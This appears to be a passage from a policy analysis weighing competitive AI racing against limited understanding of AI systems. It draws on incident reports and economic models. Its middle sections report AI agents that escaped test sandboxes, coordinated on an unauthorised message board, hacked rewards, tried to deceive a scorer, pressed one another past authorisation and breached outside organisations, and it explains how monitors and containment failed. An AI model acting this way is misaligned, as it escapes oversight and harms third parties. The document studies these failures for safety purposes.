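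The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI in a pilot review earlier that year. One of them could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

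OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, wrote that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did so about six months after withdrawing its promise to pause, so a company's written policy is a poor guide to what it will do.

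OpenAI partly stopped training twice, for a total of about 25 days. That is a first rough estimate of the trade-off between safety and speed, which models of AI races had to assume. But OpenAI spent the time mostly on security and monitoring, and nobody knows how much longer it would take to make the AI models themselves trustworthy.

### Why neither list measures the pressure

A list of documents that mention competitors includes some decisions that had other causes and omits some that competition did cause. A company might cite its rivals when it drops an expensive promise, because competition is the better explanation, even though it would have dropped the promise anyway for the sake of revenue. A team that skips a week of testing to launch before a rival is unlikely to write that down.

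The pauses are hard to interpret for a different reason. To judge how strongly competition affected a pause, we need to know how long the company would have stopped without it. Suppose a developer stopped for two weeks after an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but would have stopped for six months if it had no competitors. This would appear on the list as restraint, even though competition had shortened the pause by more than 90%.

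All of OpenAI's pauses also followed failures that were hard to ignore. OpenAI has had to inform more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, and a company that hopes to sell agents to businesses has its own reasons to stop them attacking businesses. The hazard externality implies that companies will take the least care when harm would fall on outsiders and nobody has noticed it yet. A pause after a public embarrassment is weak evidence of how a company would act in those cases.

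People inside the companies report feeling competitive pressure. Three days after OpenAI released Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer", as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that week, accused both companies of racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Governments add to the pressure. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that America could not pause because China would not.

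Such statements call for caution. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, noted that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite, and he cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits. A company that sincerely wanted a common rule would have little reason to fight these proposals, unless it objected to the details or to a patchwork of state laws.

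Better evidence would come from tracking one company as its lead grew and shrank. If it tested its models for eight weeks when it was well ahead and for three weeks when a rival had just overtaken it, competition would be the likely cause. The comparison would have to account for differences between the models, because a more dangerous model should be tested for longer regardless of who is ahead. Minutes from the meetings where releases were decided would be even better evidence, since they would show what people argued about before they had to explain themselves in public.

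### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was far from catastrophic by any definition, but the case matters because two sets of investigators have described in unusual detail how a developer lost control of its own systems.

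OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) came out the same day. Two METR employees and one Redwood Research employee wrote it after spending six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Roughly 1,200 agents, each of which should have been working alone, had found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

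METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. Wijk and colleagues admitted that, while drafting, they had considered that a report could discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions. Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that OpenAI had set the questions and that the investigators could not run the model behind most of the activity.

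### Two months of warnings

The agents' behaviour did not begin in July. They had left messages for one another during training on 12 May and gained unauthorised internet access by 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in began on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs. The company's own account gives this sequence:

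| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
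| 4–5 July | Agents crashed a shared internal service, and responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Staff rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

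Hugging Face announced the attack before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert came eight days after the break-in began, and it was about something else the agents were doing inside the company's network.

The second row is the most awkward for OpenAI. Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, yet the leaders who handled the outage eight days later did not know that it existed or why it mattered. The company could have prevented that failure without any new science, by passing on what it had already found.

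OpenAI could have found more, because it had long used models to monitor other models' chains of thought. But it focused this monitoring on staff using its agents for programming, and paid less attention to research and testing. It estimates that the monitors it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, since OpenAI improved its detection of this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. Still, the agents wrote openly about their attempts to cheat, so detecting them did not require a very sophisticated monitor.

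### Whether haste played a part

OpenAI's technical report attributes none of these decisions to a deadline or a rival. This does not show that there was no hurry, because the company limited the report to technical lessons and is separately reviewing how it responds when its models misbehave. The outside investigation by METR and Redwood did not examine whether OpenAI was in a hurry either. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing that work, lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation among the questions outside its scope.

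The strongest circumstantial evidence of haste is that OpenAI resumed testing agents' hacking abilities on 7 July. Two days earlier, it had opened a security incident after discovering that an unauthorised user had gained extensive control of an internal service. When testing resumed, no one in charge yet understood how agents had been using that service. A team with a release date to meet might restart testing this early.

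A team that thought it had found and fixed an ordinary security fault might do the same. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this, and it fits the repairs staff made, which closed particular holes but did not address the agents' tendency to look for them. OpenAI has an interest in this version, because a mistake is easier to forgive than a risk taken knowingly. Both explanations could be true, since people in a hurry ask fewer questions about a problem that seems to be over.

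OpenAI now expects its on-call teams to pause an activity if its monitors raise a severe alert and the teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty of 27 June would have counted in favour of stopping. The rule works whether the earlier reluctance to stop came from competition or from misplaced confidence, although a company under pressure could still loosen it.

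### Tests with no solution

OpenAI's test setup made trouble more likely, in ways that didn't depend on anything unexplained inside the model. OpenAI had deliberately switched off some safeguards to find out what the models could do at their most dangerous. It also gave separate agents access to the same internal service, which turned out to let them communicate and get out.

Many of the tasks were apparently impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, which is called ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board. A task from the unsolved group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one from the other 700:

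(93% ÷ 198) ÷ (7% ÷ 700) ≈ 47

The comparison does not prove that impossibility caused the misconduct, since a very hard task might have had the same effect. But OpenAI found other signs of the same pattern. The longer OpenAI let agents work, the more likely they were to use the message board, and some agents in training had begun to probe their surroundings after receiving tasks they could not complete as intended.

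OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it hard to ensure that every problem has a proper solution. A slower developer could check more of the problems, or give its agents a way to report that a task was impossible and stop. Adding that option would take much less time than checking, provided that the training also rewarded agents for using it.

### What the agents were trying to do

OpenAI identified four patterns of misalignment: cheating for reward, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It had accidentally rewarded some of this behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed the training records and found that this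 kind of cheating had become more common as training continued.

AI researchers had known for at least a decade that systems find unintended ways to earn rewards. In July, OpenAI had also described a persistent model that often looked for ways to act outside its isolated environment in situations where earlier models would have stopped and returned to the user. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had by then documented dozens of incidents in which agents at the major AI companies misbehaved.

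OpenAI had not foreseen that hundreds of agents with different tasks would organise themselves. Wijk and colleagues describe one agent that coordinated much of the work and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI found that one agent had recognised an action as unauthorised and paused, but another then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

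The attack was also useless. Within about four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. But they had read that the automatic scorer would also check how they got their answers, so they kept going for days, looking for ways to deceive that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. A developer who knew only what the agents would be rewarded for could not have predicted this behavior, because the agents acted on a false belief about the reward.

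OpenAI and its outside investigators explain the attack somewhat differently. OpenAI calls the agents' attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also describes the agents' concern with the scorer, but the difference affects the remedy, because hiding the answers better would not deter an agent that already had them. Investigators had the agents' written reasoning but could not fully explain why some agents noticed that they were breaking the rules and carried on, while at least one called the activity malicious and refused to take part.

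### What time or knowledge would have changed

A longer stop after 5 July would probably have prevented this attack, if OpenAI had used it to investigate what the agents had been doing. The company already had most of that information, and a few days might have been enough for it to reach the right people. Stopping in late May would have done more, because the model that led the attack was trained during the weeks when agents could use the first message board and reach the internet. OpenAI was therefore reinforcing the behaviour while it went unnoticed.

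The safety benefit of a pause seems to depend heavily on what people do with the extra time. OpenAI spent weeks strengthening its research environments after the July attack, but in September another model still found a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained that incident, which is an improvement. Its staff then searched deliberately for further escape routes and found some within 11 days.

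Better understanding could have helped at several levels. At the simplest level, OpenAI could have measured what the model was learning and noticed the rise in cheating during training, without understanding the model's internal computations. With a deeper understanding, engineers could have predicted that training agents to collaborate and be persistent would lead them to form a group without permission. They would then have had good reason to separate the agents properly before the test began.

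Engineers can also contain a system whose motives they don't understand, as long as the barriers hold. In these incidents the barriers failed, partly because the agents found flaws that no one knew about. OpenAI's answer is to use several independent barriers, so that one undiscovered flaw is not enough to defeat containment. This is sound practice, but it becomes less reliable as models get better at finding flaws. The developer then depends more on knowing whether the model will try to get past the barriers.

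A simple precaution might have greatly reduced the number of attackers. In preliminary experiments, giving OpenAI's models the instructions and surrounding software used in its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. If the number of attackers had fallen in proportion, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven might still have been too many, or they might have been too few to form a group. OpenAI can measure this effect but cannot explain why the instructions work so well, so it can be less sure that they would work on the next model.

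The attack took place during a test that OpenAI ran to learn what its models could do. Developers improve their understanding partly through such tests, and a developer in no hurry would want to run more of them. Slower development would leave more time to prepare each test, but it would not make testing harmless.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four incidents, in which Claude models breached outside organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests. The first cause was that nobody had made sure beforehand that the exercises had no internet connection. Without one, the models could not have reached anyone, whatever they were inclined to do. Such a check takes hours at most and would not have required the industry to slow down.

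The mistake does not show whether Anthropic was in a hurry, because careful teams also misconfigure tests when they trust a setting they have used before. Finding out would require records of how staff prepared the exercises and whether anyone asked for more time.

Detection seems to have been slow here too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dated the earliest of the tests to April. Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The period from April to the disclosure includes any time Anthropic spent investigating, so it is an upper limit on how long the breaches went unnoticed.

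Anthropic's experiments with edited evidence suggest that different models needed different remedies. Claude Opus 4.7 responded to signs that nobody had authorised the attack, so clearer instructions might have prevented its breach. Claude Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous, so instructions that relied on it to judge whether its surroundings were real would have helped much less.

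More time before the tests would have helped with Mythos 5 only if Anthropic had used it to run the kind of exercise that later exposed the problem. Its existing audits left out such exercises, so another month of them would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic could have added the exercises earlier without any advance in interpretability, but someone would have had to think of the situation first.

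## How each danger changes the size of the other

A race leaves developers less time to learn how their systems work, and rivals who don't know how dangerous those systems are find it easier to keep racing. But better understanding can also make a race faster, because developers who feel safer may give up some of the added safety to move faster. Economists have begun to model the two dangers together.

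### What a race does to understanding

Researchers increasingly use AI systems to study AI safety. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if a race doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with systems of any given capability before more capable ones replace them. Competition also pulls labour away from safety research, so developers are unlikely to make up for the lost time with extra effort.

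Secrecy slows learning too. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, recommends that companies share how they divide their computing power, whether they have trained models to look safer than they are, and what happened in any safety incidents. The group thinks companies are unlikely to share this on their own, because it is not in their competitive interest. If one company keeps an incident secret, its rivals may discover the same fault only through their own incidents.

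*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes two benefits of scaling up a technology slowly. People have time to find out whether it is harmful, and time to reduce the harm through laws, institutions or safety research. A race leaves less time for both. In turn, evidence that a system is dangerous gives rivals a reason to slow down, while a method that makes it safer weakens that reason.

### What ignorance does to a race

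Suppose three companies would each stop if they put the chance of catastrophe from their next system above 5%, and their estimates are 2%, 10% and 40%. The first company continues. The other two must decide whether to stop while a rival gets ahead and exposes them to the danger anyway. If all three knew the true figure was 10%, they would all stop, and none would face that choice.

Companies can also be wrong about each other. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, a developer that overestimates its rival's capability may put too much into its own capability and too little into safety.

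Accurate knowledge of the danger would not remove all of this pressure. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a simplified race in which people chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and also reacted to their opponent's earlier choices. The paper concludes that safety failures may arise because competition changes whether a risk is worth taking, not only because people underestimate the risk. Executives may not behave like participants in an experiment, but the result makes it doubtful that better risk estimates alone would stop a race.

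### A model with both dangers in it

The model by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies several of these links. It covers three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that fully automates software engineering and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Each company puts 5% of its computing power into safety research, chooses how much to put into capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers. At what Gan calls full speed, the companies put half of their computing power into capability research, and the period lasts 18 months.

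Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months, whatever the companies do, and because the companies' own models speed up the research. At full speed, the first half of the gain in capability takes about 15 months and the second half about three. Gan assumes that those last three months account for three quarters of the danger.

The danger in any month is

(state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × *e*^(−*S*)

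State hazard is the danger of having a system of a given capability, and it accumulates each month the system exists. Step hazard is the danger of training a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows. It depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. The stock of safety knowledge, *S*, reduces both hazards. A year of safety research at the usual level adds 1.03 to *S*, which multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

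The monthly hazards add up to a total, *H*, and the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 1 − *e*^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, which gives a 75% chance.

A twelve-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe to 40%. Nobody trains a stronger system during the pause, so there is no step hazard, and state hazard adds only about 0.02 because the systems are still fairly weak. When development resumes, the year of learning has reduced the remaining hazard from 1.39 to 0.49, which brings the total to 0.51.

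If researchers learned nothing during that year, the remaining hazard would still be 1.39, and the pause would add about 0.03 of exposure, raising the risk slightly, to about 76%. Gan finds the same effect for slower development in general. If safety research never produces any knowledge, every extra month adds exposure without reducing the hazard, so racing companies would not slow down and a common rule would not require them to.

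This conclusion depends on two assumptions in the model. Gan counts hazard only until the takeoff period ends, so hurrying through it ends the danger sooner. Gan also gives companies no option to leave the most capable system unbuilt. Someone who thinks that researchers are learning almost nothing useful, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, would reject both assumptions and conclude that nobody should start. The model does show that a slowdown that still ends in superintelligence helps only to the extent that people learn during it.

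### Why a racing company refuses to wait

Gan measures the value of delay by how much one more month would reduce *H*. When all three companies race at full speed, that value is about 0.083, or 8.3% a month. The extra month adds about 2.6% through longer exposure but subtracts about 10.8% because the companies reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

A company accepts the month's delay only if this saving exceeds what it loses by waiting. Part of the loss is that later profits are worth less, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. The rest comes from the contest for commercial leadership. A company a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with a third if all three are level. Arriving a month later than the others therefore reduces a company's expected payoff by about 2.5%, which brings the total loss to 2.75%.

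But because of the hazard externality, each company counts only a third of the hazard that its own delay would save. The month must therefore save three times as much hazard before the company will accept it, and 3 × 2.75% is about 8.3%. Gan divides this hurdle into three parts:

- 0.25% from impatience, which would remain under a common rule
- 0.50% from the hazard externality, which triples the cost of impatience
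- 7.5% from the contest, which is the 2.5% cost after the same tripling

Under a common rule, all the companies slow down together and one still wins the prize, so only the 0.25% counts. The table shows what companies do when one or both of the other forces disappear. Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the length of the second case.

| | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
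|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing companies | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest, but no hazard externality | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Hazard externality, but no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule cuts capability research almost to nothing because smaller cuts add little time. If the companies cut their research from 50% to 25% of their computing power, the period would grow only from 18 to 22 months, since their computing power keeps growing. The rule also maximises the companies' joint payoff, which leaves out losses to everyone else. A regulator that counted those losses would want to go slower still.

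Secrecy keeps the contest going. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full hazard of its own research because that research would advance everyone equally. The companies would then voluntarily slow to the pace the common rule would set. Gan presents this as an ideal case. In practice, companies publish late and leave things out, and publishing would also help rivals abroad.

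### What "91%" explains

The common rule lowers the risk from 75% to 6%, a gap of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the risk to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, and removing the contest then lowers it to 6%, which closes the other 39% of the gap. The contest's average share of the gap across the two orders is 65%.

As in the invented four-case example earlier, the order matters because some of the danger needs both causes. Here, the part that needs both is the tripling. A company that wants the prize would slow down a great deal if it counted all the hazard it caused, and a company that counts only a third of that hazard would slow down even more if there were no prize.

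The contest and the hazard externality are both part of the race. Limited understanding is present in every row of the table, because so little is known about safety that a hazard remains for the companies to ignore. The 91% therefore can't be read as the share of catastrophic risk that comes from racing, with the other 9% coming from limited understanding.

The figure also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then lowers the risk to about 4%, and the contest accounts for 69% of the gap if it is counted first and 20% if it is counted second. The average is 44%, so the hazard externality now accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

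This is because Gan assumes that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research, then makes the contest just strong enough to explain that choice. The more dangerous the technology, the stronger the contest must be to make companies go that fast. Below a full-speed risk of about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality would push companies past that speed even without a contest. Since nobody knows the true risk, nobody can say how much of real companies' speed comes from rivalry.

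### When safer methods make companies go faster

GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* describes a hypothetical breakthrough that lets developers align many of their systems with little loss of performance, and that everyone learns how to use. Yet according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, the systems that companies deploy several years later may be just as risky as before. This could happen if companies use the breakthrough to build more capable systems at the old level of risk, as a driver with better brakes might drive faster.

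In Gan's model, the companies undo only part of the improvement in this way. The next table shows the effect of changing the safety yield while the strength of the contest stays fixed.

| Safety yield, compared with the baseline | Risk if companies kept their old speed | Capability research after they adjust | Risk after they adjust | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 times | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
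| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

If researchers learned twice as much each month and the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 32%. But less hazard would then remain for another month of delay to remove, so the companies would speed up until capability research used all the computing power not reserved for safety, and the risk would fall only to 44%. Across the improved yields in the table, the companies' extra speed cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit.

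The companies also race at the maximum when safety research yields a quarter *less* than the baseline, because waiting then teaches them too little to justify the delay. In this model, companies are most willing to wait when safety research is moderately productive. Bostrom's lone developer similarly delayed longest at a middling rate of progress.

Requiring more safety research has a similar effect to making it more productive. If companies had to raise the share of their computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, they would put the rest into capability research and none into serving customers. The risk would fall to 54%, or to 4% if the requirement came with a common rule. Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and outside audits but sets no limit on speed, so he expects it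 to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

### Comparing the remedies

The model can also rank the two kinds of remedy, at least under its own assumptions:

| Change to the three-company race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | 75% |
| Safety yield rises by half | 59% |
| One company slows to the common-rule pace and the others respond | 57% |
| Every company puts 25% of its computing power into safety | 54% |
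| Only two companies race | 53% |
| An early lead counts for half as much in the contest | 49% |
| A common rule that delays arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| Safety yield doubles | 44% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

Doubling the safety yield does slightly better than a common rule with a 12-month limit, while raising it by half does clearly worse. A common rule without a limit does far better than all three, although it would hold companies back for more than four extra years. People who compare "slowing the race" with "improving understanding" therefore have to say how much of each they mean. Two people using the same model could reach opposite rankings if one pictures a global treaty and the other a one-year pause.

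The 12-month limit reflects competition from abroad. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind the United States but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying theirs. A longer delay would probably require an international agreement. The model does not estimate whether reaching such an agreement would be easier than doubling the safety yield.

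When one company restrains itself, its rivals cut research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. This supports the Chicago model, in which one company's caution can make others more cautious, but the effect is modest. One company's restraint achieves 27% of what a common rule at the same pace would.

Each remedy also removes less risk when the other is in place. Doubling the safety yield lowers risk by 31 percentage points in the race but by only about 2 points under a common rule, because researchers already have plenty of time under the rule. The rule lowers risk by 69 points at the baseline yield and by 41 points when the yield is twice as high, so the race matters less if safety research goes unexpectedly well.

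Slower learning makes the common rule more valuable only up to a point. The rule removes more risk, about 82 points, when the yield is a quarter below the baseline, but it removes none when the yield is zero. Somewhere between those two levels, slowing down stops being a remedy for poor understanding and starts to make the danger worse. At half the baseline yield, Gan's search found no stable outcome in which all the companies race at the same speed, so the model gives no figure there.

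### What the extra months go on

A 12-month delay under the common rule leaves a 47% risk, partly because the companies still devote only 5% of their freed computing power to safety and use the rest to serve customers. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), describes a better use of the same 12 months.

The companion paper models only one company and a regulator, which promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed roughly 1% and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. The company spends the first year putting all its computing power into safety research, then follows the full-speed development schedule from the beginning. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so the capability research that once needed half of it now needs only an eighth, and the rest can go to safety.

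This plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is considerably less productive than Gan's main estimate. However, customers get no service for the first two years and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If safety research is as productive as Gan estimates, a 7.5-month learning period is enough to keep both promises, and customers lose only 4.1%.

Keeping both promises still depends on how fast researchers learn. Without any protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it nearly six times. If all the computing power went to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at Gan's estimated productivity, and the whole task would take at least 17.2 months of the 30 that the deadline allows. If productivity were below 57% of the estimate (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan could keep both promises, and the regulator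 would have to choose between more danger and more delay.

Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research. Dario Amodei argues that today's models have made it far more productive than it was a few years ago. That may well be true, but a regulator would need to know how much hazard a month of research removes, and the results so far are mostly better scores on tests for known faults.

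The AI Futures Project would rather slow AI development late in the takeoff period, when the danger is greatest and more capable systems can help with safety research. It criticises fixed limits on computing power because most of the time they add comes early. Gan agrees that later research may be more productive, but notes that waiting leaves the earlier stages unprotected. A late pause also cannot undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

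### Where the numbers come from

The AI Futures Project gave the figures of 18 months, 75% risk and three companies only "for the sake of example". It also guessed that a system of strict outside risk assessments could reduce the risk to about 40%. Gan treats that 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and calculates the safety yield that would produce it. The safety yield, the model's measure of how fast people learn about AI, is therefore derived from a guess about regulation and uses no evidence from safety research.

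Changing other assumptions affects the results less. When Gan varies them one at a time, removing the contest first closes between 69% and 96% of the gap between racing and the common rule. This is fairly strong evidence that the contest matters a great deal in models of this type, but it doesn't make the individual risk estimates reliable. Gan's study is also a working paper, so its conclusions may change.

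Gan also counts only misalignment as a catastrophe. With enough safety knowledge, the hazard in his formula falls almost to zero at any speed, so a race among developers with full understanding would be harmless. The model leaves out war between rivals, and it leaves out a winner whose system works as intended using it to dominate everyone else. If these outcomes are likely, the race is more dangerous than the tables suggest.

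The companies in the model also choose a research share once and keep to it, so they can't respond to what a rival does. Many people hope that restraint would spread through such responses.

### When rivals can respond to each other

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Amodei agreed, but said an agreement would be very hard to enforce. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask why two firms might keep going when both would rather stop.

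Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), models two firms that can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a constant rate *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible only once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, and the hazard never falls as that gap grows.

Firms that "pace" keep exactly level with safety research. Firms that race add an extra 1 − *g* of capability in each unit of time. A firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate β as its rival's does. If both race, each gains from its own progress but loses from the other's, so the extra growth in profits is (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm slows down while the other keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)α. Comparing these two quantities with the hazard from racing gives three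 cases:

- if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint by both firms is not
- if it lies between the two quantities, each firm will pace if the other does and race if the other does
- if it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.7, both firms would be better off pacing, but a firm that expects its rival to race whatever happens will race too.

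The modeled firms know the hazard exactly, but real developers can act only on their estimates of it. Suppose the true hazard is 0.7 and one firm thinks it is 0.3. That firm sees nothing to gain from pacing, and once it races, its better-informed rival has good reason to race too. Research that measured the hazard convincingly could therefore make restraint possible even if it did not reduce the hazard.

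Faster safety progress also discourages racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. At a constant hazard of 0.3, firms would have raced before, but now pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not. When safety research moves at nearly the firms' top speed, a firm that keeps level with it gives up very little growth.

Gan also finds that a higher safety yield makes companies race faster, but under different assumptions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see each other and have a clear safe limit to stay behind, so they can use safety progress to go faster without taking more risk. Gan's companies have no such limit and cannot react to each other. Real developers seem closer to Gan's companies for now, because nobody can say where the safe limit lies.

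A period of racing can also leave firms so far ahead of what they understand that slowing down no longer serves their interests. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm races forever if safety research has fallen far enough behind, because a pause would sacrifice too much growth and the firm would remain exposed to disaster while safety caught up.

### Hidden progress

Developers often use a new model internally before they release it, so rivals may not know how far ahead it is. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a capability and deploying it, during which the rival sees nothing. A firm that secretly starts to race can go undetected for the length of the lag. With a lag of six months and *g* = 0.5, the firm would gain a lead equal to three months of development at top speed before its rival could respond.

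Pacing cannot last when the hazard is below 0.5, however short the lag. Between 0.5 and 1, it lasts only if the lag is short enough. With the values used above and a discount rate of 3, the maximum lag is about 0.2 units of time for a constant hazard of 0.7, and about 0.6 for a constant hazard of 0.9, where one unit is the time a racing firm takes to gain one unit of capability. At a hazard of 1 or more, pacing can last with any lag, because a secret race would be too dangerous for the firm that started it.

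Firms could therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators such as METR could work inside the companies and report on models before release. Such evaluators would address both dangers, since the access they need to check a company's pace could also help them find faults in its models.

But more openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that cannot start again once they stop. Each is unsure whether its rival is a rational competitor or one that will never stop. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. If trust is moderate, both firms may stop immediately, or both may race until disaster strikes. Somewhat faster detection of a rival's stopping can then make things worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. Stopping immediately becomes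 stable again only when detection is fast enough.

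## How experts rank the two when asked

Gan's results cannot show how large either danger is, because the risk they start from was only an example. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead asked 272 experts from 37 countries for their own estimates of 24 AI risks. The panel ranked competition between developers among the five most severe risks and the difficulty of understanding AI systems lower. The panel was not really comparing the two, however, so its ranking supports the view that racing is the greater danger less than it seems to.

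### What the panel did

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and can revise their answers after reading one another's anonymous ratings and reasons. They held three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. Experts did this twice, once assuming that nobody would add new precautions against AI risks and once assuming that companies and governments would make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts.

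The threshold for catastrophe was fairly low. More than a million deaths would count, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Grey and Segerie's definition requires harm to a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's percentages are therefore far too high to use as estimates of the chance of deaths on that scale.

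Without new precautions, these five risks had the highest mean severity:

| Risk | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9 to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0 to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1 to 27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1 to 24.8% |
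| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9 to 18.1% |

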